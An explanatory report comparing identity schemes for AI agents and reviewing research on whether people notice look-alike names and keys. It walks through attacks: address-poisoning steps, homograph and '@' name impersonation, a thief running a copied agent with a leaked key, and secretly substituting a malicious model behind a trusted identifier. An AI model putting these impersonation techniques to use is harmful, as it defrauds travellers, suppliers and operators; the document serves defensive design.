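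Their main remedy is to publish the log's root on a separate public ledger at regular intervals. HOL's *HCS-27 Standard*, which defines the format, lets the publisher choose the interval and gives five minutes as an example. After a root is published, the log's operator can no longer rewrite or backdate the entries it covers. But the ledger does not show whether those entries were true. If the authority and the log register an impostor as Acme, the ledger will timestamp the false entry accurately, and Acme will still have to find it.

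The other remedy is for an agent to register with one company and have another log the registration. That would need several competing authorities that follow common rules, which the draft lists as future work.

### DNSid and the responsible party

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) starts from a hypothetical agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know who was responsible for the agent, which key it used and whether anyone had revoked that key. The auditor can't learn this from current DNS records, because the domain may have changed hands since.

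Acme would publish one signed text record for each agent. The record gives the domain of the party responsible for the agent, along with the places to find that party's key, the agent's key, its current status and its log. The agent's own name doesn't have to mean anything, and one example in the draft is agent-7f3a9c2b.example. A contractor could even run an agent for Acme under the contractor's own domain, with a record that points to acme.example as the responsible party. To check the agent, a hotel's software would go through these steps:

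1. It fetches the text record from the DNS.
2. It downloads Acme's key from a server at acme.example and checks the signature on the record.
3. It connects to the agent at the agent's own name and checks the web certificate.
4. It retrieves the log entry that began the relationship, checks that both Acme and the agent signed it, and traces the agent's present key back to the one in that entry.
5. It asks the status service whether the agent is still active.

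The key that checks a record's signature has to come from Acme's domain, so a fraudster can't pass off a record as Acme's just by writing "acme.example" in it. DNSid also uses separate keys for Acme and the agent. A thief with the agent's key can pose as the agent until Acme revokes the key, but can't change the record of who is responsible. Stealing Acme's key would let someone sign a false record, but not answer a challenge as the existing agent.

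Step 4 isn't ready for general use. Ihsanullah's draft specifies what a log has to record but doesn't define any log formats, leaving those to separate documents for each kind of log. A hotel that has never dealt with Acme could complete this step only if its software happened to support Acme's log.

DNSSEC is recommended but not required. Without it, an attacker who can alter DNS answers can't forge Acme's signature, but can replace Acme's record with a validly signed one that names somebody else as responsible. Step 4 should expose the switch, because the agent's own key must also have signed the log entry, and the hotel downloads that key from a server with a valid web certificate for the agent's name. If the hotel couldn't complete step 4, it would have to spot the switch by noticing that the responsible domain was acrne.example instead of acme.example.

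The chain of responsibility ends at whoever registered that domain. Identifying them may require help from a registrar or registry, or legal action. Ihsanullah presents this as a form of privacy that the authorities can lift when necessary. This arrangement would help an investigator after an incident more than a traveller deciding whether to pay. Where a platform hosts agents for many customers, the platform is the responsible party, and only its internal records show which customer gave the instructions. DNSid also does not check whether the responsible party is trustworthy.

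DNSid handles changes in domain ownership better than most schemes. A new owner of acme.example could publish its own record but could not continue the old log history, so an agent that claimed years of service would have a history only a few days old. But if Acme itself replaced the key that signs its records, the current draft would give it no way to prove that it was still the same company, and a cautious hotel might treat it as a new owner.

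### Groundmark and signed requests

*DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) defines the core of Groundmark, a simpler scheme with no registration authority or log. Acme puts the agent's public key directly in a DNS record, and the agent signs every web request it makes.

The signature covers the type of request, the server's address, the exact page and the time. If the request has contents, such as booking details, the signature also covers a hash of them, so somebody who intercepted a booking could not change three nights to thirty without invalidating the signature. The hotel rejects any signature made more than five minutes ago, whereas the ChatGPT signatures that SeatGeek described lasted an hour. The hotel can also require the agent to include a number that it uses only once, which stops anyone from sending the same booking twice within the five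 minutes.

Noss and Jeftovic are stricter than Ihsanullah about DNSSEC. They require the hotel's software to reject the agent if the software can't confirm the DNS signatures. They consider this reasonable for operators who have chosen to take part, although it excludes the many domains that don't use DNSSEC.

A successful check shows that the request came from somebody with the key published for travel.acme.example. It doesn't identify the person or company behind the domain, and Noss and Jeftovic deliberately keep anonymous agents as a normal use of the system. They advise individuals to publish their agents under a provider's domain to keep their own domains private, in which case the name identifies only the provider.

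An operator that wants to identify itself can publish a second record, which points to a signed statement from an identity service. The statement might confirm that the service has verified the operator. The hotel can insist on such a statement, and it must treat anything the operator says about itself as unverified. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that the identity service has to disclose how it checks, a requirement Noss regards as the main difference from rival proposals. The rule is useful, but the hotel still has to decide which services to believe, since a fraudster could set one up.

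Groundmark keeps no public log of past keys, which makes it simple to run but makes some attacks harder to detect. If Acme's DNS host or a registry signed a false key for one hotel, Acme might never find out. If somebody steals the agent's key, Acme can delete the DNS record, and other computers should stop using the key within about five minutes, as long as Acme followed the draft's advice on how long they may store it.

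### ENSIP-25 and two-way confirmation

Agents that use Ethereum can register under a standard called ERC-8004, which gives each agent a number. A registry entry can claim any ENS name, so the claim alone doesn't prove that the agent is linked to that name. In March, ENS (2026) introduced ENSIP-25, which lets the name's owner confirm the claim.

Suppose Acme owns acme.eth and its booking agent is number 42 in the registry. The agent's entry lists acme.eth. Acme then adds a text record to acme.eth whose label contains the registry's address and the number 42. A wallet or website that finds the agent in the registry reads the name, looks for the matching record and accepts the link only if that record exists. If the entry lists acme.eth but the record is missing, somebody may be using Acme's name without permission. If the record exists but the entry doesn't list acme.eth, one of them is probably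 out of date.

Any text in the record confirms the agent. ENS suggests "1", but an owner who typed "0" or "no" would also confirm it. To withdraw the confirmation, the owner has to clear the record.

The check proves that the party behind the registry entry and the owner of the ENS name agree. A squatter who holds acme.eth can enter an agent in the registry, confirm it and pass. ENS suggests that websites could show a badge for agents that pass, which would invite the same misunderstanding as the checkmarks that Nostr developers asked app makers to remove. The check also doesn't identify who is on the other end of a conversation, so a hotel would still have to challenge the agent to prove that it controls entry 42. And if the hotel's software reads the blockchain through a gateway, the gateway could fake both halves of the confirmation.

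ENS is modest about the design, which it says does not try "to solve agent identity in full".

### The five meanings compared

The table compares what each scheme establishes with the five things a person might mean by "which system".

| | ANS | DNSid | Groundmark | ENSIP-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable operator | Control of the domain proved; company identity optional | Responsible domain proved; its owner may be private | Control of the domain proved; legal identity optional | Control of the ENS name proved; no legal identity |
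| Network address | Host name proved | Host name proved | Not checked | Not checked |
| Software version | Declared and logged | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Model weights | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Running instance | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Who could forge it | A domain thief, or the registration authority and log together | A domain thief, but with a new history | A domain thief, the DNS host or a registry | A thief with the name's key, or a gateway |

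Anyone who steals the agent's own private key can also pose as the agent under all four schemes, until the operator notices.

In the WorkOS case, if the researcher's tool had used any of the three domain-name schemes, the company could have gotten a domain to contact. With ANS, WorkOS might also have learned which release the researcher had declared. It would not have learned from any scheme which model determined the agent's actions or which run of the agent took the records.

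Only ANS records the software's version. It also takes the most work to operate, since every update requires a certificate, a log entry and new DNS records. DNSid and Groundmark take less work because they leave out the software, which may be reasonable for a traveller who mainly wants to know whom to complain to.

### How far adoption has got

ANS has the most institutional support. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched ANS as one of its projects, with a seven-document specification and eleven supporting organisations. The supporters include Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce, according to CircleID.

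The Linux Foundation described the specification as "now formalized", but the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the published documents drafts under active development. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article written by AI agents, reports that all seven documents were still at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 on 19 November. A GoDaddy employee had proposed changing their status to "Active" three days earlier, but the project had not yet accepted the change. The April IETF draft reached its expiry date on 15 October.

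The early use that the Linux Foundation cites is connections between tools. For example, AGNTCY's directory of agents can now verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder passes the conformance tests of another discovery standard. Figures for how many agents have registered, or how often anyone checks them, are harder to find. The April draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for each registration authority. At that rate, one authority would need about 114 years to register a billion agents once, and every software update counts as another registration. Serving as many agents as some engineers expect would take many authorities or much faster ones.

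CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found that the reference implementation used "mock cryptography" for demonstration. The alliance produced the review with the help of AI, which is one reason to check it against the software itself. The project's documentation, copied on ecosyste.ms, now lists a registration authority that issues identity certificates, a permanent log built on a Merkle tree, and a program that checks the log's receipts offline, so the June finding may apply to earlier code. But documentation cannot establish that the cryptography is sound, and an operator would want an independent audit of the current code before relying on it for payments.

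On 22 September Identity Digital turned the division developing DNSid into a separate business called Known, in which it remains an investor. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports that Known appointed four more advisers on 2 December, and that its council already included Vint Cerf and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. The DNSid specification is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and the June version expires on 31 December.

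The IETF itself has moved slowly. At its July meeting in Vienna, it held an exploratory session, called DAWN, on how agents could find one another. By September it had not formed a working group, and participants were still discussing what such a group should do, according to Domain Brief. They also had several other proposals to consider, including Verisign's for two new types of DNS record, one describing how to connect to an agent and the other listing the names under which to look for agents. Some of these proposals could work together, since finding an agent and establishing who is responsible for it are separate tasks. Others overlap, so an operator that wanted every hotel to be able to check its agent might have to publish records for more than one.

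### The domain industry's interest

The full title of Alan Wallace's CircleID commentary continues "and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". Domain companies would have more to sell if every agent needed a name in the DNS. ANS came from GoDaddy, which sells domains, and DNSid came from Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million of them. Noss used to run Tucows, another domain company, and Jeftovic works for easyDNS.

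The number of domains a company has to buy depends on the design. ANS, Groundmark and DNSid all work with names such as travel.acme.example, which Acme can create under its existing domain without buying anything. But Ihsanullah writes that DNSid's privacy and accountability are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain. A company that followed this advice for a thousand agents would have to register and renew a thousand domains. This arrangement would earn a registry the most money, but there is also a real technical reason for it, since names under one domain reveal that the agents belong together.

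The industry replies that the DNS already does this job at a scale no new system could quickly match. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem* that the internet "already has the blueprint". Ihsanullah argues in more detail that almost every connected computer can look up a domain, that web certificates and e-mail checks already depend on the DNS, and that there are established procedures for disputes. Ihsanullah adds that a new naming system would need its own root of trust, and its developers would have to persuade everyone to install it.

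This argument is strong on looking up keys, and the short list of working websites in Namecoin shows how hard it is to start a naming system from scratch. It is weaker on identity. Courtney and colleagues themselves write that the DNS "does not verify identity". Noss and Jeftovic say that registrars verify their customers under established policy, but Christian Huitema's objection about the sellers' commercial incentives applies here too. If Huitema is right, the businesses proposing these schemes would lose sales by making the check most needed for the $50,000 payment.

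Choosing ENS instead would not remove the conflict of interest, because ENS also charges rent for its names. Competition might reduce it. The ANS draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority, a log or a rating service, so operators could in principle leave one that charged too much. But Courtney and colleagues have left the fees, the rules for allocating names and the handling of disputes to a later paper, so nobody yet knows what an ANS name will cost Acme or who will settle the dispute if a stranger registers a similar one.

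## Do people notice when a name or key is wrong?

If a stranger registers a name that resembles Acme's, ANS, DNSid, Groundmark and ENSIP-25 will all confirm it, because the name does belong to the stranger's key. So a person has to notice that it is the wrong name. Researchers have measured how well people do this when they read web addresses, compare keys for messaging, and send real money to an address they think they know. None of these studies involved agents, but most of the new agent names are domain names or contain one, so people would probably treat them the same way.

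### Reading a web address

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, asked 94 people in the United States which website each of up to 19 web addresses belonged to. About a third were real addresses of well-known companies, and the researchers had disguised the rest with tricks that fraudsters use. Participants saw only the text of each address and were warned that some would be hard to read. The researchers counted a company's name, a domain or a remark that the address was fake as a correct answer. Even with this generous scoring, participants got 93% of the real addresses right but only 40% of the disguised ones.

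| Trick | Example | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | paypal.com | 93.0% |
| Misspelling | twittter.com | 69.8% |
| Letters from another alphabet | ρayρal.com, with a Greek rho for each p | 52.7% |
| "Secure" added to a familiar name | secure-gmail.com | 36.2% |
| Familiar name before an @ | fb.com@n593.biz | 32.1% |
| Familiar domain moved to the left | bofa.com.sign-in.info | 31.1% |

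People noticed wrong spelling far more often than they noticed a familiar name in the wrong place. A web address belongs to whoever registered its domain, which is the ending and the word just before it, and that owner can put anything to the left of the domain. The last address in the table belongs to the holder of sign-in.info and has nothing to do with Bank of America. Nearly three quarters of the participants mainly looked for a company's name, and only 16% looked for the domain. On addresses like the last one in the table, people who looked for a company's name got 28.6% right, compared with 47.6% for those who looked for the domain.

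The result for the @ sign is relevant to e-mail-style names. In a web address, a browser treats whatever comes before the @ as login details, so a fraudster can write "fb.com" there. In a name like acme.example@agents.example, a customer of the hosting company may likewise have chosen the first part. People might read such names more accurately than the disguised web addresses because they see the @ in e-mail addresses every day, but two thirds of the answers in the experiment were wrong.

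Participants also overestimated their own skill. Of the 94, 91 said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address. Their most common way to judge whether a link was safe was to look for "https", which an impostor's site can also have. Scores on a questionnaire about security habits were not statistically significantly related to the results.

Genuine names can look wrong too. In another exercise, participants highlighted the parts of an address that helped them identify the site. One address, secure05b.chase.com, belonged to a real Chase bank page, but six people singled out "secure05b" as suspicious. An agent name such as DNSid's agent-7f3a9c2b.example would probably raise the same doubts.

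Participants who saw the addresses with browser aids, such as darker type for the domain, got 61.1% of all addresses right, compared with 56.1% for the others. The setting was artificial, and Reynolds and colleagues note that people in some earlier studies did better against certain tricks when they saw the page or message around the link. In other cases, the page itself misleads people.

### Showing the owner's verified name

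Until 2019, Chrome displayed a company's legal name beside the web address if the issuer of the site's certificate had checked the company's identity. ANS offers operators the same kind of certificate. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1% of Chrome's users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, some should have hesitated when it was missing.

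People behaved much the same whether or not they saw the name. On sites with such certificates, both groups submitted forms on about 43.5% of page visits. When Chrome offered to fill in saved card details, people accepted 55.9% of the offers without the name on display and 55.5% with it. People who saw the name were more likely to click on it and open a panel of information about the site, but some of those clicks may have been accidents. The sites were genuine and had the right addresses, so the experiment resembles an attack that uses a nearly perfect copy. A missing name might still matter to someone who is already suspicious for another reason.

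Thompson and colleagues also surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain about a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some participants saw the wrong country code next to the company's name, such as the one for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it. One American wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." The wrong code had no significant effect on how comfortable participants felt about logging in.

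The country code matters because legal names are not unique. A researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Stripe, Inc", incorporated in a different US state from the payments firm of that name. A correct legal name can also be unfamiliar. The certificate for mint.com, a personal finance site, showed the name "Intuit Inc." An agent that displayed its operator's verified legal name would have both problems.

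In a further survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85% said Google and 13% correctly identified it from the address. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar, including one that showed only "tinyurl.com", and none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. Many participants explained that the page looked familiar. An agent that writes fluently and knows about a traveller's last booking could presumably seem familiar too.

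On 10 September 2019 Google removed the company name from Chrome's address bar. The PKI Consortium (2019), a certificate-industry group, lamented the end of "online brand protection". The field data suggest most people had not been using the company name.

### Comparing keys

People do not have to rely on names if they can compare key fingerprints. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) tested eight ways of presenting fingerprints, including pictures, on 661 people. Each participant compared fingerprints under realistic conditions and faced a simulated attack.

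The attack succeeded 6% of the time in the best arrangement and 72% in the worst. Pictures were quick and intuitive, but some worked much better than others. Asking people to pick the matching fingerprint from a short list performed poorly, though it had seemed promising because nobody can just click "yes". Even at 6%, about 60 of every 1,000 Acme customers who compared an impostor's fingerprint with the real one would accept it.

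Longer key fingerprints make an exact match harder for an attacker to find, but they also give a person more places to miss a difference. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie report that their 162 participants made significantly more errors that threaten security as length increased, especially with the longest fingerprints. They conclude that the codes in Signal and WhatsApp provide considerably less security than people usually assume. A name made of twelve random words would have the same problem.

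### Look-alike addresses and real payments

Cryptocurrency users compare keys, or parts of them, whenever they check a payment address. An Ethereum address is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, computed from the owner's public key. Wallets often shorten it on the screen, and users often check only the beginning and end, as *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes. Fraudsters exploit this with an attack called address poisoning. If a traveller had paid Acme's agent this way, it could go as follows:

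1. A fraudster's program sees the payment on the public ledger.
2. The program generates key pairs until it finds one whose address begins and ends like Acme's.
3. It places that address in the traveller's payment history, for example by sending a tiny sum from it.
4. The traveller wants to pay Acme again, copies the wrong address from the history and sends the money to the fraudster.

The fraudster can also make it look as if the traveller has paid the false address before. Popular tokens let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from somebody else's account, and wallets may list that transfer with the real payments.

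Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, calculate that matching *d* digits of any one of *r* target addresses takes about 16ᵈ/*r* attempts. Matching the first three and last four digits of a single address therefore takes about 268 million attempts, which the graphics card they tested could make in half a second. The same card would need more than four years to match 14 digits of one chosen address, but only about 140 seconds to match 14 digits of any one of a million addresses. One group of attackers matched 20 digits, which is half the address.

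Tsuchiya and colleagues searched two blockchains, Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, for address poisoning attacks between July 2022 and June 2024. They found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Victims sent 6,633 payments to look-alike addresses and lost at least $83.8 million. The true total is higher because the researchers counted payments in only a few currencies, which left out one well-known loss of about $68 million. A separate study of Ethereum, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (2024), confirmed losses of about $90 million.

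About one attempt in 41,000 succeeded, but this doesn't show that people nearly always noticed the fake address, because many may never have opened their payment history or had any reason to pay the imitated address again. An attempt cost only about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain, so the attacks could be profitable even with a low success rate. One group spent $2.7 million to collect $29 million.

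The successful attacks give better evidence of what victims checked. In 79% of those on Ethereum, the victim had received several look-alike addresses, and victims disproportionately sent money to the one most similar to the real address or the one that arrived first. This suggests that some victims looked at the digits, but not at enough of them. One victim sent about $2 million to a fraudster and then another $2 million within ten blocks, apparently without noticing anything wrong.

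Larger losses have followed. *Even Wang Chun Wasn't Immune* (Yael, 2025), a post on a wallet maker's blog, reports that on 20 December 2025 someone copied a false address from their recent activity and sent it 49,999,950 USDT, tokens worth about a dollar each. The amount is 50 short of 50 million, which is consistent with a small test payment beforehand. Security advisers recommend such tests, but Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* reports that attackers now run programs that watch for them. After a test payment reaches the right address, the attackers can put a look-alike address into the sender's history before the main payment. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

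A readable name would replace the strings of digits that people fail to check, but imitating a name takes no computing. If acrne.eth is available, a fraudster could register it for a few dollars a year to imitate acme.eth.

Names would also make typing mistakes more dangerous. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million in total, that people seem to have sent to mistyped addresses with no attacker involved. A mistyped string of digits almost never belongs to anyone, but someone may well have registered a mistyped name in the hope of such mistakes.

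### One name and three imitations

Suppose a traveller has dealt with travel@acme.example and saved its key under the private name "Holiday bookings". Three impostors, each with its own key, now send the traveller messages.

| Name on the screen | Would the traveller notice? | Would a browser-style check catch it? | Would the address book catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| travel@acrne.example (r and n in place of m) | Perhaps | Only if it compares the name with acme.example | Yes |
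| travel@аcme.example (Cyrillic а in place of the Latin letter) | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it looks for mixed alphabets | Yes |
| acme.example@agents.example (a label chosen by a customer of a hosting company) | Probably not | No, because agents.example is an honest company | Yes |

In the first case, the experiment on web addresses gives some hope, since participants judged 69.8% of the misspelt ones correctly. But they were looking for tricks, and a traveller reading a message about a cancelled flight probably isn't. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers warn people when a domain resembles a popular one. That would protect a large airline, but a small company like Acme is unlikely to be on a list of popular domains.

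The Cyrillic letter looks the same as the Latin one in most typefaces, so the traveller would do worse than the 52.7% in the experiment, where some of the substitutes were visibly odd. Software can tell the two letters apart because they have different codes. Browsers show a domain that mixes alphabets in an encoded form, in this case xn--cme-5cd.example. A name written entirely in Cyrillic would pass a check for mixed alphabets, so software also needs a table of lookalike letters.

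A browser has no grounds to flag the hosting company's domain, which is genuine, has a valid certificate, and may have thousands of honest customers. To detect a problem, software would have to check whether the part before the @ contains another company's domain, which ordinary domain checks do not do.

The address book catches all three because, like any list of petnames, it compares keys rather than spelling. But it has to make the mismatch obvious, because people who did not notice when a company's name was missing in Chrome are unlikely to notice when the words "Holiday bookings" are missing.

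### Is the domain still a dependable signal?

The companies that sell domains are more optimistic. In October, Identity Digital, the registry firm behind DNSid, published Mohan's *When AI Makes Everything Look Real, the Domain Still Tells the Truth* (2026). Mohan argues that clumsy writing no longer gives a fraud away, because AI can produce polished messages and convincing websites in minutes, but that people "still have one dependable signal" in the domain. An impostor who copies everything on Acme's site still cannot copy the registration of acme.example.

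This is true of the DNS as long as nobody has taken over the domain or its records. But Mohan also says that people can check the registered domain in a few seconds, and participants in the experiments often got this wrong. One of Mohan's examples puts a credit union's domain in front of another domain that a stranger could own. Participants in 2020 recognized this trick only 31.1% of the time.

Some of Mohan's other evidence also weakens the case. Over a year of simulated phishing messages, 29% of IT staff clicked on at least one. In a survey of 1,120 people who manage domains or other digital products, only 41% of the British respondents and 27% of the Americans said they check registration records when they judge a website.

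Wrong web addresses have become harder to notice as the number of possible endings has grown. Roberts, Walter and colleagues, in *how .you .spot .whoswho .online .sucks*, report that the number of general endings grew from about two dozen to about two thousand after 2012, and argue that this deceives users. Someone who remembers only "acme" cannot know which of the two thousand endings the company uses. Reynolds and colleagues found that people correctly identified only 34.5% of addresses in which an uncommon ending hid the real domain, as in twitter.com-issues.support.

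Training can help with misplaced names. Reynolds and colleagues cite several studies which found that videos or interactive lessons made people better at detecting fraudulent messages. But training cannot help when the difference is not visible. Stark, who worked on both of the Google-backed studies of web addresses, warned in *The URLephant in the Room* (2019) that an attacker may design an address that even an expert could not tell from the real one.

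For anything that involves money or account details, Mohan tells people to ignore the link and type the known address or open a saved bookmark. This is good advice, but it has people use a name they already trust instead of judging the one in the message. The domain is a dependable signal for software that already knows which domain to expect, but a weak one for a person reading an unfamiliar name.

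### Letting software do the checking

Arguably, people should not have to make these checks, because a program can compare all 40 digits of an address, or every letter of a name, without being affected by fatigue or logos. Thompson and colleagues similarly recommend that browsers interrupt people when something looks wrong, instead of displaying a sign of safety and relying on people to notice when it is missing. They point out that designers have already improved the warnings about faulty certificates so that fewer people click past them.

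Saved contacts are the strongest of these tools, but only their owner should be able to add them. Address poisoning works because many people use their payment history as an address book, and strangers can add entries to that history. A wallet could refuse to fill in a payee from anywhere except the owner's saved contacts. Yael recommends using an address book and checking the full address on a separate hardware device. Neither precaution helps someone who saved an impostor's key.

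Software can also warn people on first contact, although a warning about every new agent would soon become useless. If a traveller dealt with 500 new agents in a year and one was an impostor, 499 of the 500 warnings would be false alarms. A better design would compare each new name with the traveller's saved ones and show a warning only when it closely resembles one of them: "This is not the agent you saved as Holiday bookings, although its name is similar." This would catch acrne.example for anyone who had saved Acme's agent, however small the company, but it would not help someone dealing with Acme for the first time.

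Alerts about changed keys raise a similar problem. Operators replace keys for ordinary reasons, and if people saw an alert each time, they would learn to dismiss it. Software can accept a new key without an alert if the old key has signed it, and stop the payment if not. A thief who stole the old key could also sign a new one, so a wallet could delay large payments for a day or two after a key change to give Acme time to notice and warn its customers.

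When the software stops a payment, it should not have the traveller compare two fingerprints, given how often people accepted false ones in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. It could offer to call the number on an old invoice, or to wait. The traveller would still have to decide whether the explanation is believable, because the software cannot verify whether Acme really lost its key.

If an agent shops for the traveller, the traveller has to make some of these decisions in advance. They might let it pay saved contacts freely, require it to ask before paying anyone new, and forbid it to override an alert about a changed key. The agent could apply those rules more consistently than a person reading names on a phone. But if it finds a cheap room from an operator that none of the traveller's contacts has dealt with, the traveller still has to decide whether to take the risk, even when the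 operator's name matches its key.

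## What does a name identify when the agent can be copied?

The traveller's address book caught all three impostors because none of them had the saved key. It treats anyone who can sign with that key as the agent the traveller met before. Naming systems generally rely on the same assumption, that each key stays with one holder. This is fairly safe for a person whose key never leaves a phone. But an agent is a collection of files, and its private key is one of them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy the packaged software, the saved model or the key as often as they like, and that cryptography offers no way to tell the copies apart.

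Any machine that holds the private key can compute a valid signature, and the verifier's check does not depend on which machine or model produced the message.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that e-mail-style identifiers suit agents badly because they presuppose a trusted registrar and a single lasting endpoint, while operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed. The paper argues for self-certifying identifiers instead. With these, a copy that makes a new key gets a new identifier, but a copy that takes the old key also takes the old identifier, so changing the format of names doesn't solve the problem.

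### What a signature still proves

| What happened | What a valid signature still proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator runs many instances with one key | A holder of the key signed | Which instance signed |
| A thief copies the agent together with its key | A holder of the key signed | Whether the operator or the thief signed |
| A thief copies the model weights without the key | A holder of the key signed, which the copy cannot do | Which other agents run the same weights |
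| The operator puts a new model behind the old name | A holder of the same key signed | Which model chose the action |

Sharing a key is harmless as long as nobody needs to tell the instances apart. Suppose one instance of Acme's agent promises a hotel on Monday that it will pay for late cancellations, and another instance, which has no record of the promise, refuses to pay on Tuesday. The hotel can hold Acme to the signed promise, but it can't tell from the signatures whether one instance changed its position or two instances disagreed. Sharing can also expand an agent's permissions. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) describes programs in which several agents use one set of credentials, so an agent meant for minor tasks may be able to act with another's privileges.

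If a thief copies only the weights, the copy may write exactly like Acme's agent, but it will fail the hotel's challenge. It could still deceive people who judge by its style. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) discusses users who feel that an unfamiliar text is typical of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A human parody or another company's model can produce the same feeling, so recognising a style does not identify the source. Identical weights are not evidence of theft, because some developers publish their models for anyone to run.

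A new model behind an old name is harder to detect because the operator still has the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes an attack in which someone registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. The signatures still verify, but the reputation comes from a model the operator no longer runs. Honest operators also replace models under the same name, usually to improve the agent, and most customers would probably expect that.

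### A stolen key among 500 instances

Suppose an invented shop runs 500 instances of a purchasing agent under the name orders@shop.example, all with one key.

1. On Monday a backup of one instance leaks, with the private key in it.
2. On Tuesday a thief starts the copy on another computer and orders 40 laptops from one of the shop's suppliers, for delivery to a new address.
3. The supplier's software sends a challenge. The copy signs it, and the signature verifies.
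4. On Friday the supplier's invoice arrives, and the shop finds no such order in its records.
5. The shop revokes the key. Suppliers that check for revocations now reject the thief's copy, along with all 500 of the shop's own instances.

The shop has to create a new key, install it on 500 instances and publish it. Suppliers that saved the old key will see a warning, and a signature made with the old key can't prove that the new one belongs to the shop, because the thief could have made it. The shop's past orders also become doubtful, because the thief could sign an order now and date it to the week before the leak. The supplier would need an independent record of when an order arrived, such as an entry in a transparency log, to tell a genuine old order from a forged one.

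The shop could instead give each instance its own key. If the leaked backup held only the key of instance 317, the shop could revoke that key and leave the other 499 instances running. Its records would also show which instance placed each order. But a supplier could no longer save one key for the shop. If each instance also had its own public name, the supplier would see orders-317@shop.example one day and orders-042@shop.example the next, and would learn to ignore the numbers. Five hundred names could also make one shop look like many separate buyers.

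A better arrangement keeps one readable name and adds a second layer of keys. The shop publishes an issuing key under orders@shop.example and uses it to sign a certificate for each instance's key. The supplier's software checks the certificate and shows only the readable name, while the instance number stays in the record for later disputes. The issuing key now needs the most protection, because if it was in the leaked backup, the thief can create any number of instances that appear genuine.

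The certificates could also expire after an hour. A thief who opens last night's backup in the morning would find only expired certificates. A thief who copies a running instance at a random moment would have 30 minutes on average before its certificate expired. To keep 500 instances running all day, the shop would have to issue 12,000 certificates. If its issuing service failed for an hour, none of the instances would have a valid certificate.

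| | One shared key | A lasting key for each instance | A one-hour certificate for each instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a thief can use one stolen instance's key | Until the shop revokes it | Until the shop revokes it | An hour at most |
| What the shop stops by revoking that key | All 500 instances | One instance | One instance |
| Whether records identify the instance | No | Yes | Yes, if the shop keeps its issuing records |
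| What a supplier saves | One key | 500 keys, or one issuing key | One issuing key |
| What else can go wrong | One leak affects everything | The shop loses track of 500 keys | The issuing service fails or a thief gets its key |

The one-hour limit works only if the thief cannot renew the certificate. A complete copy of an instance might ask the issuing service for a new one. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, addresses this with a check before each certificate is issued. Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE, the software that carries out the check, examines the account under which the program runs, a hash of its packaged software and details of the machine. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get another program's certificate just by asking for it. *AIP* lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE.

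These certificates can contain readable names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example spiffe://corp/agents/procurement, on a credential valid for minutes. The key can change many times a day while the name stays the same. However, the name is most informative inside the company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the issuing service can check a program only because it knows and controls the machines, and that agents often work across companies that don't share such control. The supplier would have to trust the shop's claim that its service had checked the right program.

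Another way to protect the shop is to keep the key out of the instances. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that hold credentials and act on an agent's request without handing them over. If the shop's vault did the signing, all 500 instances could keep one name and one public key, and a backup of an instance would contain no private key. A chip that does not release its key could offer similar protection on one machine. A thief who controlled a running instance could still request signatures from the vault, but the shop could cut off that instance without changing the key. This seems the simplest arrangement for a shop whose customers and suppliers need only one name, though the instances could not sign anything while the vault was down.

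### Passing work to agents that an agent creates

Agents also create helpers, which may exist for only a few seconds. Giving a helper the main key would repeat the shop's mistake. *AIP* proposes a chain of signed permissions, in which each agent that passes on work can reduce what the next one may do but cannot increase it. If a traveller wanted a hotel in Lisbon, the chain could work like this:

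1. The traveller's software signs the first block. It allows Acme's agent to book a hotel, spend up to $600 and pass the work on through at most three handovers, all before midnight.
2. Acme's agent creates a helper with its own key pair and signs a second block. The helper may book only in Lisbon and spend up to $450. The block also gives the reason for the handover.
3. The helper creates a payment agent and signs a third block, which allows it only to pay a hotel deposit of up to $150.
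4. The hotel's software checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it. It then challenges the payment agent to prove that it holds the key in the last block.
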